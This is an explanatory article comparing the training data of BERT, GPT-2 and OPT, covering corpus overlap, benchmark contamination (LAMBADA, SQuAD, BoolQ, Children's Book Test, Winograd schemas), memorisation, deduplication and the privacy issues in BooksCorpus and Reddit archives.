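# The training corpora of BERT, GPT-2 and OPT: overlap, benchmark contamination and memorisation

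## Background: the three models and the terms used

BERT, GPT-2 and OPT are families of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to words in context. Google released BERT in 2018, OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta released OPT in 2022. A model's pretraining corpus is the text it learns from before any training on a particular task. The three models' corpora contain different mixtures of books, web pages, encyclopaedia articles and Reddit threads. These corpora overlap with one another and with the tests that researchers use to score the models. A model may therefore score well partly because its corpus contained material from the test. It may also be able to reproduce text that the writers never meant to circulate.

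All three are far behind the models of late 2026. Researchers still study them because outsiders can identify much of their training text, while most leading developers do not disclose theirs. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the main models of 30 developers, counting only those with results out before September 2024. Four came with open training data, and five more came with an adequate account of how far their data overlapped with public tests. Disclosure appears to have become worse since. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies make public, the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. (The 2025 edition also added new criteria and new companies, so the fall is not purely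 a change in behaviour.)

### The three models

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two models in *BERT*, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They pretrained both on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of 11 tasks. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task, with a small output layer added and every parameter free to change. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a film review, and marking the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. On GLUE, a collection of such language tasks, the larger model scored 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best. Pretraining took four days on as many as 64 chips, and fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud processor.

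In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million to 1,542 million parameters, on WebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit. They called only the largest GPT-2, but the name now commonly covers all four. They then tested the models on tasks without training them further for those tasks, a setting known as zero-shot. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. The prompts for translation and factual questions included example pairs, but the model's parameters did not change. The largest model beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

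*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of models designed to match the sizes and scores of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose parameters outside researchers could not inspect. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta released those up to 66 billion openly and offered researchers the largest on request. The training text was about 180 billion tokens of books, news, web pages and Reddit threads, much more than BERT's 3.3 billion words. The team tested the models on 16 tasks with zero, one or a few worked examples in the prompt. Average scores roughly matched GPT-3's with no examples, but OPT lagged behind on some tasks with one or a few.

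These differences in testing change how contamination can affect a score. BERT is fine-tuned on a labelled training set before it is tested, so anything it stored about a test item during pretraining must persist through fine-tuning to affect the score. GPT-2 and OPT are tested without fine-tuning, so their answers depend only on pretraining and the prompt.

### Two ways of predicting words

All three models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. BERT, for example, splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257. OPT uses the same tokenisation as GPT-2.

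BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The training procedure picks 15% of tokens at random. If it picks "dog" in "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin and colleagues, the input usually becomes "my ___ is hairy". The model then uses "my" and "is hairy" to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a filler for the gap, and training adjusts the parameters to make "dog" more probable. Because the blank never occurs in fine-tuning, the procedure uses it for only 80% of the chosen tokens. It replaces 10% with random words ("my apple is hairy") and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT was also trained to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another in the corpus.

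GPT-2 and OPT are next-token models, which learn to predict each token from those before it. In the same sentence, they predict "dog" from "my", "is" from "my dog", and "hairy" from "my dog is". They can't use "is hairy" to predict "dog", because those words come later. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities they assign to its tokens.

Every token is a target on each pass through the corpus in a next-token model, but only about one in seven is in BERT. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for roughly 40 passes, so each token was a target about six times on average. This difference is one reason to expect the two kinds of model to store their training text to different degrees.

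### Perplexity

The standard measure of how well a next-token model predicts a text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Inverting the probability of the whole text and taking the Nth root gives the same number. A textbook chapter, *N-gram Language Models*, gives an example with a vocabulary of three colours and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, as if it were choosing at random among three options at each step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096. Its perplexity is the fifth root of the inverse, about 1.89. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token in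 the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity comes out artificially low when the test text was part of the training text, so a low value can be a sign of exposure. But the value also depends on how it is computed. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a longer text has to be split into pieces. In Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a large GPT-2 scores 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles when the pieces are separate blocks. The same model scores 16.44 on the same articles when the pieces overlap so that almost every token has at least 512 others before it as context. Anyone who uses low perplexity as evidence of exposure therefore has to keep the procedure and the tokenisation fixed.

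Perplexity is not well defined for masked models, because they do not predict text from left to right. Devlin and colleagues report a version of it for BERT's masked tokens (3.23 for the largest configuration), but BERT predicts each one from the words on both sides of it, so the figure is not comparable with GPT-2's.

### Overlap, contamination, memorisation and exploitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Benchmark designers used to specify the training set too, and they kept the test set separate from it. Now, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, developers choose their own training text and other people write the tests, often publishing them on the web or building them from text already there. To look for text that appears in both the training data and the tests, researchers often compare n-grams. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram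 Language Models*, define an n-gram as a sequence of n words, so "My dog is" is a 3-gram. An n-gram can also be a sequence of n tokens.

Four things can be true of a test item, and people often confuse them. Suppose a benchmark contains the invented question "Who was the last keeper of the lighthouse at Skerrow Point?", with the answer "Ida Venn".

*Overlap* is any text that two collections have in common, whether or not it affects a score. For example, the pretraining corpus might include a page about a different lighthouse that contains the words "who was the last keeper of the lighthouse". The corpus and benchmark then share an 8-gram, so a search for shared 8-grams will flag the question even though the corpus doesn't contain the test item.

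*Contamination* is the presence of the benchmark's test items in the training text. If the corpus includes a quiz site's copy of the question and its answer, the benchmark is contaminated. This may have no detectable effect, since the page is one among millions and the model may give "Ida Venn" no more probability than it would have without the page.

*Memorisation* means that a model has stored a specific training text. It is usually measured by whether the model can reproduce that text word for word. If a hundred sites had copied the quiz page, the model might well continue the opening words of the question exactly as the page does, including the name. The benchmark score could still stay the same if the model does no better on this item than on similar ones missing from the corpus. This could happen because the test offers four names to choose from, in a format unlike the quiz page, or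 because fine-tuning has since altered the parameters.

*Exploitation* is a gain in a task score caused by having the test items in the training text. Because the definition is causal, a correct answer alone does not establish exploitation. A model asked to choose a lighthouse keeper's name from four options may have learned it from a history of the lighthouse, which is the kind of knowledge the benchmark is meant to measure, or may have guessed. Establishing exploitation requires a comparison. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) split a test set at random, add one part with its labels to BERT's pretraining text, and keep the other part out. They define memorisation as the difference between the two parts in how often the pretrained model fills in the right label, and exploitation as the difference in task accuracy after fine-tuning. This measure of memorisation covers only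 the label, so it is narrower than word-for-word reproduction. In some of their experiments, BERT memorised labels without exploiting them.

### With or without the answer

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of contamination. Input contamination means the corpus contains the question or passage of a test item but not its answer, and input-and-label contamination means it contains both. A web page listing pub quiz questions without the answers would cause only input contamination of the lighthouse item.

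The form of contamination depends partly on how the benchmark was made. GLUE's public files omit the test labels, so web copies of those files contain only the inputs. One GLUE task asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and it takes its sentences from Wikipedia. Dodge and colleagues found more than half of these sentences, without the labels, in C4, a large collection of web pages. Summarisation is a harder case because the correct answer is itself a piece of text. If the reference summary was ever on the web, a model can learn to copy it instead of summarising.

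Dodge and colleagues consider a test set unsuitable once its labels are in the corpus. They treat input contamination as less serious, but warn that it can make results misleading when a model gets few or no training examples, which is how GPT-2 and OPT were tested. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination more narrowly, as leaks that give some signal of the correct label. This ordinarily excludes a question without its answer. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues use "train-test overlap" for the extent to which test data appears in training data, which is close to contamination in the wider sense. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each study counted.

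### Scores and privacy

A benchmark score is useful mainly as an estimate of how a model will do on material it has not seen, and exploitation makes that estimate unreliable. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues give an example involving GPT-4, a later model. OpenAI had reported strong results and no contamination on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. In outside tests, the model then solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but these factors would not easily explain a drop from every problem to none.

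Memorisation alone is a privacy problem if the model outputs someone's address or medical history, even if the text is unrelated to any benchmark and no score went up. Even reliable evidence that a particular document was in the corpus could reveal, for instance, that a person had posted in a certain forum.

The documentation of OPT shows how little attention data about people got at the time. Zhang, Roller and colleagues published a questionnaire about their training data in which they answered twice whether the data relates to people. In one place they said that some documents do, such as news articles and Wikipedia descriptions. In the other they answered "No" and marked the questions about notice and consent that follow as not applicable, although the corpus included a large archive of Reddit conversations.

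## What each model was trained on and which texts they share

No corpus was used to train all three models. BERT and OPT share two, BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia. GPT-2 and OPT were both trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but the pages come from separate collections, and OPT's imitates GPT-2's. BERT and GPT-2 have no named source in common.

| Collection | Contents | BERT (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | OPT (2022) |
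|---|---|---|---|---|
| BooksCorpus | self-published novels | yes | no | yes |
| English Wikipedia | encyclopaedia articles | yes | removed | yes, from the Pile |
| WebText | pages linked from Reddit up to December 2017 | no | yes | no |
| OpenWebText2 | pages linked from Reddit up to 2020 | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| Stories | web pages with a story-like style | no | no | yes |
| CC-News, updated | news articles, September 2016 to September 2021 | no | no | yes |
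| Pile-CC | general web pages | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| Project Gutenberg | books from before 1919 | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| OpenSubtitles | film and television subtitles | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| USPTO Backgrounds | background sections of US patents | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| DM Mathematics | mathematical problems | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
| HackerNews | comment threads from a technology site | no | no | yes, from the Pile |
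| Pushshift Reddit | Reddit comment threads | no | no | yes |

Comparing the names of the training collections gives only a rough idea of how much text the models share. BERT and OPT were trained on different copies of Wikipedia, which changes every day. Collections with different names can also contain the same page. The actual overlap depends on how each collection was assembled and what was removed from it.

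### BERT: self-published novels and Wikipedia

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 800 million words of BooksCorpus and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They kept only Wikipedia's running text, leaving out lists, tables and headers. They used whole documents rather than shuffled sentences so that the model could learn from long continuous passages. In *RoBERTa*, a retraining of BERT on more data, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) report that the two sources total 16 GB of text. Another team got 13 GB from the same sources, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to how Wikipedia was cleaned.

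Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created BooksCorpus as training text for a project to match scenes in films with passages in books. They scraped free ebooks of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own work. They documented the corpus in a few sentences and six summary figures, including 11,038 books and about 985 million words. It was later used to train more than thirty language models.

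Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the files years later. They downloaded the files from the original authors' website through a security flaw, which they reported. The word and sentence counts matched the published ones exactly, so their copy was probably the original version or very close to it.

The 11,038 books include only 7,185 different ones. Bandy and Vincent looked for repeated file names and then compared the files that shared a name. For all but five of the 2,930 repeated books, the copies were identical. The files are sorted into folders by genre, and the repeats seem to come from books listed under more than one.

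| Copies of the book | Different books | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

Just over a third of the files are therefore repeats. Google may not have trained BERT on these exact files, but the word counts are similar. Bandy and Vincent counted about 812 million words in the separate book files, copies included, and Devlin and colleagues reported 800 million. Without the copies, the total would have been nearer 530 million if the repeated books were of average length, so the copies were probably still there when Google trained BERT. In that case, a novel with five copies would have appeared about 200 times over BERT's 40 or so passes, compared with 40 times for a novel with one. This matters because models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in training.

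The audit also found 98 empty files. Another 655 files were shorter than the supposed minimum of 20,000 words, and 291 of those were shorter than 10,000, which suggests that the scraping or conversion had cut many books short. One folder held only the first 28 words of a book that was complete in another folder.

Many of the books carried notices that should have kept them out of a public dataset. An instruction for readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy occurred 788 times. Two different notices forbidding redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes, occurred 111 and 109 times. Bandy and Vincent also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings on Smashwords and found that 406 now cost money. Nobody had asked the authors for permission, and when a journalist told one of them about the dataset, the author replied, "It didn't even occur to me that a machine could read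 my book". Many authors had included a personal email address in the text so that readers could contact them.

The selection of books is also lopsided. Romance makes up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in April 2021, and the collection has a separate folder of 600 vampire books. The comparison is loose because the site had grown since the scrape and the BooksCorpus figure counts a book once for every folder it appears in. The collection has very little non-fiction, so most of the factual prose in BERT's training data came from Wikipedia.

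### GPT-2: pages chosen by Reddit votes

Radford and colleagues wanted text from as many subjects as possible. They collected every link from Reddit to an outside page that had at least 3 karma, the score a post gets from other users' votes. They took this score as a sign that people had found the page interesting, useful or funny. They filtered pages this way because much of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was unintelligible, and checking pages by hand would have cost too much.

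This produced 45 million links. The team used two tools to extract the text of the pages, removed duplicates and did some further cleaning. The GPT-2 results come from a preliminary version of the corpus that includes no links created after December 2017. This version has slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, two and a half times the size of BERT's corpus.

Radford and colleagues also removed all Wikipedia documents from WebText, because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia and they worried that overlap between training text and tests would complicate their analysis. GPT-2 therefore shares neither of BERT's two sources. But other websites quote and copy Wikipedia articles, and a filter for Wikipedia's own pages would probably miss most of this text. Similarly, the team added no book collection to WebText but later found Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book* in it.

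OpenAI never released WebText, so outside researchers use OpenWebText, a replica that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published in 2019. Like WebText, it was built from pages linked from Reddit with at least three upvotes. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten large corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and counted 8,005,939 documents and 41.2 GB in OpenWebText, very close to the figures for WebText. They list it as the counterpart of GPT-2's training data but note that it is not the same dataset. The contents could still differ despite the similar size, because pages disappear or change between scrapes and different extraction tools keep different parts of a page.

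### OPT: three older collections combined

Meta's team built OPT's corpus mostly from material that others had already gathered. Part of it came by way of RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues wanted to find out how much BERT would improve with more text, and assembled over 160 GB:

- BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, as used for BERT (16 GB)
- CC-News, 63 million English news articles from Common Crawl, gathered between September 2016 and February 2019 (76 GB)
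- OpenWebText (38 GB)
- Stories, a part of Common Crawl (31 GB)

Myle Ott, Naman Goyal and Luke Zettlemoyer worked on RoBERTa and later on OPT. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues reused BooksCorpus and Stories from RoBERTa's training data and extended CC-News to 28 September 2021. BooksCorpus, a set of novels scraped for a film project, thus became part of the training data for a model with 175 billion parameters. Stories consists of pages chosen because they resembled Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Zhang and colleagues also tested OPT on such puzzles.

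The second source was the Pile. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe it as 825 GiB of mostly English text in 22 parts, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and emails from the bankrupt company Enron. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and data, released it after BERT and GPT-2 had come out, so neither could have been trained on it. One of its parts, OpenWebText2, is modelled on GPT-2's WebText corpus and adds links up to 2020 and pages in several languages.

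Zhang and colleagues used only eight of the Pile's 22 parts. They left out some because these made training unstable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, causing sudden spikes in the size of the gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter. They judged others unsuitable but did not explain why. The omitted parts included Books3, a very large set of commercially published books, and BookCorpus2, a newer scrape of Smashwords. A search of the whole Pile can therefore find text that OPT was not trained on.

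The third source was Reddit conversation. The Pushshift project has collected Reddit data since 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) reports that the project's archive goes back to the site's beginning and was at the time updated in real time, with a new file for download each month.

The training data of GPT-2 and OPT thus drew on Reddit in different ways. Suppose someone posts a link to a newspaper article, the post gets 3 karma, and people comment on it. WebText could include the article but not the comments, which are in the Pushshift archive. OPT's training data could include both, because it draws on that archive and on OpenWebText2, which uses Reddit in the same way as WebText. This matters for privacy because GPT-2 was trained mainly on pages that someone had published on the web and others had thought worth sharing, while OPT was also trained on what people wrote to each other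 in discussion threads.

Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread for OPT's training data. Comments on Reddit form a tree, since several people can answer the same comment, but a language model needs its text as a single sequence. If Ana and Ben each comment on a post, Cal answers Ana, Dee answers Cal, and Eve answers Ben, the longest chain is Ana, Cal, Dee, and the comments by Ben and Eve are removed. This removed about 66% of the archive's text. Finding someone's comment in the Pushshift files is therefore weak evidence that OPT was trained on it, especially if nobody replied to it.

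### Removing duplicates from OPT's corpus

With so many collections, the same document was bound to turn up more than once. Zhang and colleagues removed documents whose Jaccard similarity to another document was at least 0.95. This measure treats each document as a set of elements. It divides the number of elements that two sets have in common by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

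If the elements are words, the sentences "the ferry leaves at nine" and "the ferry leaves at ten" share four (the, ferry, leaves, at) of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. In practice the elements are usually short runs of words or characters, which makes the measure sensitive to word order too.

A threshold of 0.95 is strict. Two documents with 1,000 distinct elements each reach it only if they share at least 975 (975/1,025 is about 0.951). Two copies of a news article that differ only in a date or byline would normally count as duplicates. But if a web page quotes a 1,000-element article in full and adds 1,000 other elements, the similarity is only 0.5 and the procedure keeps both documents. It therefore removes repeated documents but keeps most repeated passages, including a test question within a longer page.

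Comparing every pair of documents in such a corpus would take far too long, so the team used MinHash, which turns each document into a short list of numbers. MinHash applies many hash functions, each of which assigns a pseudo-random number to every element of the document, and keeps the smallest number from each. For each function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of numbers that match estimates that similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups documents by pieces of these lists, and the program compares only documents in the same group.

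Zhang and colleagues remark that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advise others to clean it further. Elazar and colleagues later found that 139 million of the 210.6 million documents in their copy had at least one exact duplicate. Those 139 million documents contained 64.6 million distinct texts. Much of the repetition was deliberate. Gao and colleagues wanted models to train more often on the better parts, so a single pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and Project Gutenberg two and a half times. Pile-CC is the only one of the eight parts Meta used that is not repeated in this way. If Meta worked from the standard release, its clean-up removed the deliberate repeats along with the accidental copies.

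The same clean-up should have removed the repeated novels in BooksCorpus, provided that Meta stored each book as one document. OPT was also trained for fewer than two passes over its corpus, since its schedule covered 300 billion tokens and the corpus held 180 billion. A novel that appeared between 40 and 200 times in BERT's training may therefore have appeared only once or twice in OPT's. Comparisons of how much the two models memorised from BooksCorpus should allow for this difference.

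### How large the parts of OPT's corpus are

Zhang and colleagues give the total size of OPT's training corpus as about 180 billion tokens, or 800 GB, but don't give sizes for its parts. The best available figures for the parts are in *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). They rebuilt ten of the twelve parts to check whether text produced by OPT models came from the training data. They left out the updated CC-News because of its size, and Stories because the original was no longer available.

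| Part of OPT's corpus | Tokens in the reconstruction (billions) |
|---|---|
| Pushshift Reddit | 264.2 |
| Pile-CC | 53.2 |
| OpenWebText2 | 16.4 |
| Wikipedia | 12.1 |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 10.0 |
| DM Mathematics | 7.4 |
| OpenSubtitles | 5.5 |
| Project Gutenberg | 3.1 |
| HackerNews | 2.1 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.1 |
| Total | 374.9 |

These figures are only rough estimates. The total is more than twice Meta's, even with two parts missing. Most of the excess is in the Reddit data, where the reconstruction seems to include the side branches that Meta removed. Cutting the Reddit data by 66% would reduce it to about 90 billion tokens and the total to about 200 billion.

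The Pile's deliberate repeats explain some of the rest, because Oh and colleagues did not remove duplicates. Their copy of Wikipedia has 16.9 million documents, but the sizes that Gao and colleagues report imply only about 6 million distinct ones, and the Pile includes each three times. The document counts for USPTO Backgrounds and HackerNews, which the Pile includes twice, are nearly double what they should be.

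If the figure of 90 billion is about right, Reddit conversation made up roughly half of OPT's training data. The share may have been smaller, because Meta used only a subset of the Pushshift archive and then removed duplicates. BooksCorpus made up well under 1% of the training data.

### Measured overlap between the collections

Most of BERT's training text probably also appears in OPT's corpus, except for Wikipedia passages that changed between the two copies. BERT's corpus is 16 GB and OPT's is 800 GB, so the shared text is nearly all of BERT's corpus but about 2% of OPT's. Other parts of OPT's corpus are unlikely to add many more of the same novels because, as Gao and colleagues point out, BooksCorpus consists of self-published work, while collections such as Project Gutenberg consist of books from publishers.

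The training data of GPT-2 and OPT is harder to compare, because nobody outside OpenAI can search WebText. The closest measurement compares two public stand-ins, OpenWebText and the Pile. Elazar and colleagues computed a hash of each document's full text and counted the hashes that two corpora shared. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. Half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText, or about 4 million, also occurred in the Pile.

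The true overlap between those two is probably higher, because a single extra space gives a document a different hash, so formatting differences can hide many matches. The study found no exact matches between two collections of scientific papers, even though one is a cleaned version of the other. Elazar and colleagues explain the 50% by saying that the Pile includes OpenWebText. The Pile's creators say it includes OpenWebText2, an extended version, which may be why the match is large but far from complete.

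Applying this figure to GPT-2 and OPT requires two assumptions. The first is that the whole Pile can stand in for the eight parts OPT used. This substitution probably makes little difference, since the Pile's ordinary web pages are mainly in OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, and OPT used both. The second is that OpenWebText can stand in for WebText, which no one can check without the original. It seems safe to say that GPT-2 and OPT were trained on many of the same pages, probably millions, but no one can give a reliable percentage.

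### What outsiders can still inspect

OPT's sources are better documented than GPT-2's, but Meta did not distribute the combined corpus. Researchers have to obtain the collections separately, and several were already unavailable in 2022 or have become harder to get since.

The makers of BooksCorpus took it off their website and now advise visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. A ready-made replacement, called BookCorpusOpen or BookCorpus2, contains 17,868 books that were free in August 2020, with less romance and more science fiction and adventure than the original. A passage missing from the replacement could still have been in the original. Copies of the original do seem to circulate, however. The version Oh and colleagues used in 2024 has 74,006,376 lines, almost exactly the number of sentences in the 2015 release.

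Biderman, Bicheno and Gao wrote in *Datasheet for the Pile* (January 2022) that anyone could download the Pile from its official website or a mirror. The download included Books3, which came from a copy of a private file-sharing site. Access to Books3 later became restricted, which is a problem for research on models trained on the full Pile. It matters less for OPT, because Meta had left Books3 out.

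In 2023, Reddit changed the terms on which outside programs could access its data through its interface, but the older Pushshift files have remained in use. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a version covering the 20,000 largest forums from June 2006 to December 2022, and mentions a newer one with 40,000. Neither is the exact selection that Meta used.

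Before training, Meta removed duplicates, the side branches of threads, and repetitive phrases such as "Chapter One" and the standard Project Gutenberg notice. Finding a text in one of the public collections therefore shows that it was in the material Meta started from, but not that it was still there when training began.

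## Benchmarks built from the same sources as the training text

Some overlap between a test and a training corpus can be predicted from the test's source, without searching either one. If a test's passages come from BooksCorpus, they are in the training data of any model trained on the whole corpus. The source also shows which results need checking, and whether the training data is likely to include the passage, the answer or only text in a similar style. It does not show how much the overlap changed scores, and test items can also reach a corpus by other routes.

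| Test | Where its text comes from | Models trained on that source | What they share with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | novels in BooksCorpus | BERT, OPT | passage and answer |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs with newly written questions | BERT, OPT | passage |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia passages with questions from Google searches | BERT, OPT | passage |
| Children's Book Test | children's books from Project Gutenberg | OPT | passage and answer |
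| Winograd schemas | short puzzles written by experts | OPT, through the Stories corpus | style |

### LAMBADA and the novels in BooksCorpus

LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict its last word. In one passage, a woman tells a man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", the word to predict. Many other words would fit that sentence on its own.

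Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) selected the passages in *The LAMBADA dataset* in two stages. They first discarded any passage whose last word was fairly easy for any of four simple language models to predict. They then kept a remaining passage only if two people in a row guessed the last word from the whole passage and ten others, with three guesses each, failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 passed. The final test has 10,022 passages averaging 75 tokens, and none of the language models the team tried predicted the last word correctly in more than 1% of them.

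LAMBADA's passages come from BooksCorpus, and the answer to each is the next word of the novel. A next-token model trained on the novel is therefore trained on the test item itself, because its parameters are adjusted to predict the same word from the same context. This is input-and-label contamination, even without a separate answer key.

Paperno and colleagues foresaw the problem. After removing duplicates and books with potentially offensive content, they randomly divided the remaining 5,325 novels into two groups. They took the benchmark's passages from 2,663 novels and set aside the other 2,662 as training text for the models to be tested. Because no novel was in both groups, a model trained on this text could not benefit even from background about a character elsewhere in the same book.

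Neither BERT nor OPT was trained with LAMBADA's split between training and test novels in mind. LAMBADA's training novels contain 203 million words, about a quarter of what Google took from BooksCorpus for BERT. Zhang and colleagues also used BooksCorpus for OPT and describe no step to remove the test novels. Paperno and colleagues had chosen BooksCorpus for LAMBADA partly because outside knowledge would be less useful with unpublished novels, but that advantage disappeared once the same novels became standard training text.

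The exposure affects few of the results that the models' creators published. Zhang and colleagues did not include LAMBADA among the 16 language tasks on which they tested OPT, and LAMBADA does not suit BERT well, because BERT was not built to continue a text. The exposure matters more to anyone who later runs OPT on LAMBADA and compares it with a model that was not trained on the novels. GPT-2 was tested on LAMBADA, but its training data included no book collection, so any overlap would have come from web pages.

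The papers that introduced LAMBADA and OPT neither test nor estimate how much training on the test novels raises a model's LAMBADA score. The original division of the novels would allow a direct experiment. One could train a model on all the novels and a second, otherwise identical model on a version in which other self-published novels replace the test novels. Deleting the test novels without replacing them would also leave the second model with less fiction to train on. The difference in LAMBADA scores would then measure the effect of exposure to the test novels. The effect could be small for OPT, which made fewer than two passes over its deduplicated corpus.

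### Questions about Wikipedia passages

SQuAD and BoolQ share less with the training text. For SQuAD, paid workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers are words in the paragraph. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. BERT and OPT were both trained on Wikipedia, so their training text probably includes most of the passages. But Wikipedia contains neither the workers' questions nor the yes-or-no labels.

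Suppose a paragraph says that a bridge opened in 1932 and the question asks when it opened. The training text contains the year but doesn't mark it as the answer to that question. The test also supplies the paragraph, so having seen it in training is a much smaller advantage than it would be on LAMBADA. It may still help, since a model can process familiar text more easily or recall a fact without finding it in the passage. If the tester leaves out the passage, the test measures what the model remembers from training, and Wikipedia is a legitimate place to have learned the answer.

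Zhang and colleagues report that OPT and GPT-3 both score close to what a model would get on BoolQ by always giving the more common answer, so OPT has little success there for overlap with its training text to explain. GPT-2 should be less exposed than BERT or OPT to benchmarks built from Wikipedia, because its training corpus, WebText, excludes Wikipedia's own pages.

An experiment on other models gives some idea of how much Wikipedia matters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter next-token models on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources at a time. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model trained on the full collection. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, lowered scores on Wikipedia-based questions by 1.3%. Removing books or Common Crawl lowered them more, by 3.5%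 and 3.2% respectively.

This suggests that a model can do well on Wikipedia-based questions without being trained on Wikipedia. Other sources repeat many of the same facts, and some copy the articles. But the figures are imprecise, because the team trained only one model for each set of sources. Removing Wikipedia also appeared to raise scores on one group of tests by 7.2%, which is hard to explain except as noise. The experiment removed all of Wikipedia, including its facts and its style, so it does not isolate the effect of training on the test passages.

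### The Children's Book Test and Project Gutenberg

Like LAMBADA, the Children's Book Test uses passages from books and asks for a missing word. Each item is 21 consecutive sentences with one word removed from the last sentence. According to *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of reading tests, the missing word can be anywhere in that sentence, whereas LAMBADA always removes the final word. Paperno and colleagues say that nobody filtered the items to make sure that a reader needs the earlier sentences.

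The books come from Project Gutenberg, which is also in OPT's corpus, so OPT was probably trained on many of the passages with the missing words in place, as with LAMBADA. Zhang and colleagues did not include this test among their 16 tasks either, so the overlap mainly affects later comparisons.

Well-known children's books also circulate outside Project Gutenberg. WebText, for example, contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in the test. BERT's training text is less likely to include the test's books, because BooksCorpus consists of self-published novels.

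### Winograd schemas and the Stories corpus

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Experts wrote the standard set of 273 questions so that grammar and simple word associations would not reveal the answer. Guessing at random gives a score of 50%.

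*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) used language models to answer these questions. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the version the model gave the higher probability. They got better results by comparing only the probability of the words after the candidate. Otherwise the model might choose "suitcase" merely because "trophy" is a rarer word.

They then built a training corpus to suit the test. They compared every document in a Common Crawl collection with the test questions by counting shared n-grams of one to four words:

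score = [1 × F₁(1) + 2 × F₁(2) + 3 × F₁(3) + 4 × F₁(4)] / 10

Here F₁(n) measures how closely two sets of n-grams match. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which are the shares of each set found in the other. The weights make a shared run of four words count four times as much as a shared single word. Trinh and Le kept the top 0.1% of documents, nearly a million, and called the result Stories because most were narratives. The highest-ranked document describes a boy whipping a pony that refuses to jump a gate, and it uses "he" and "him" to refer to several characters.

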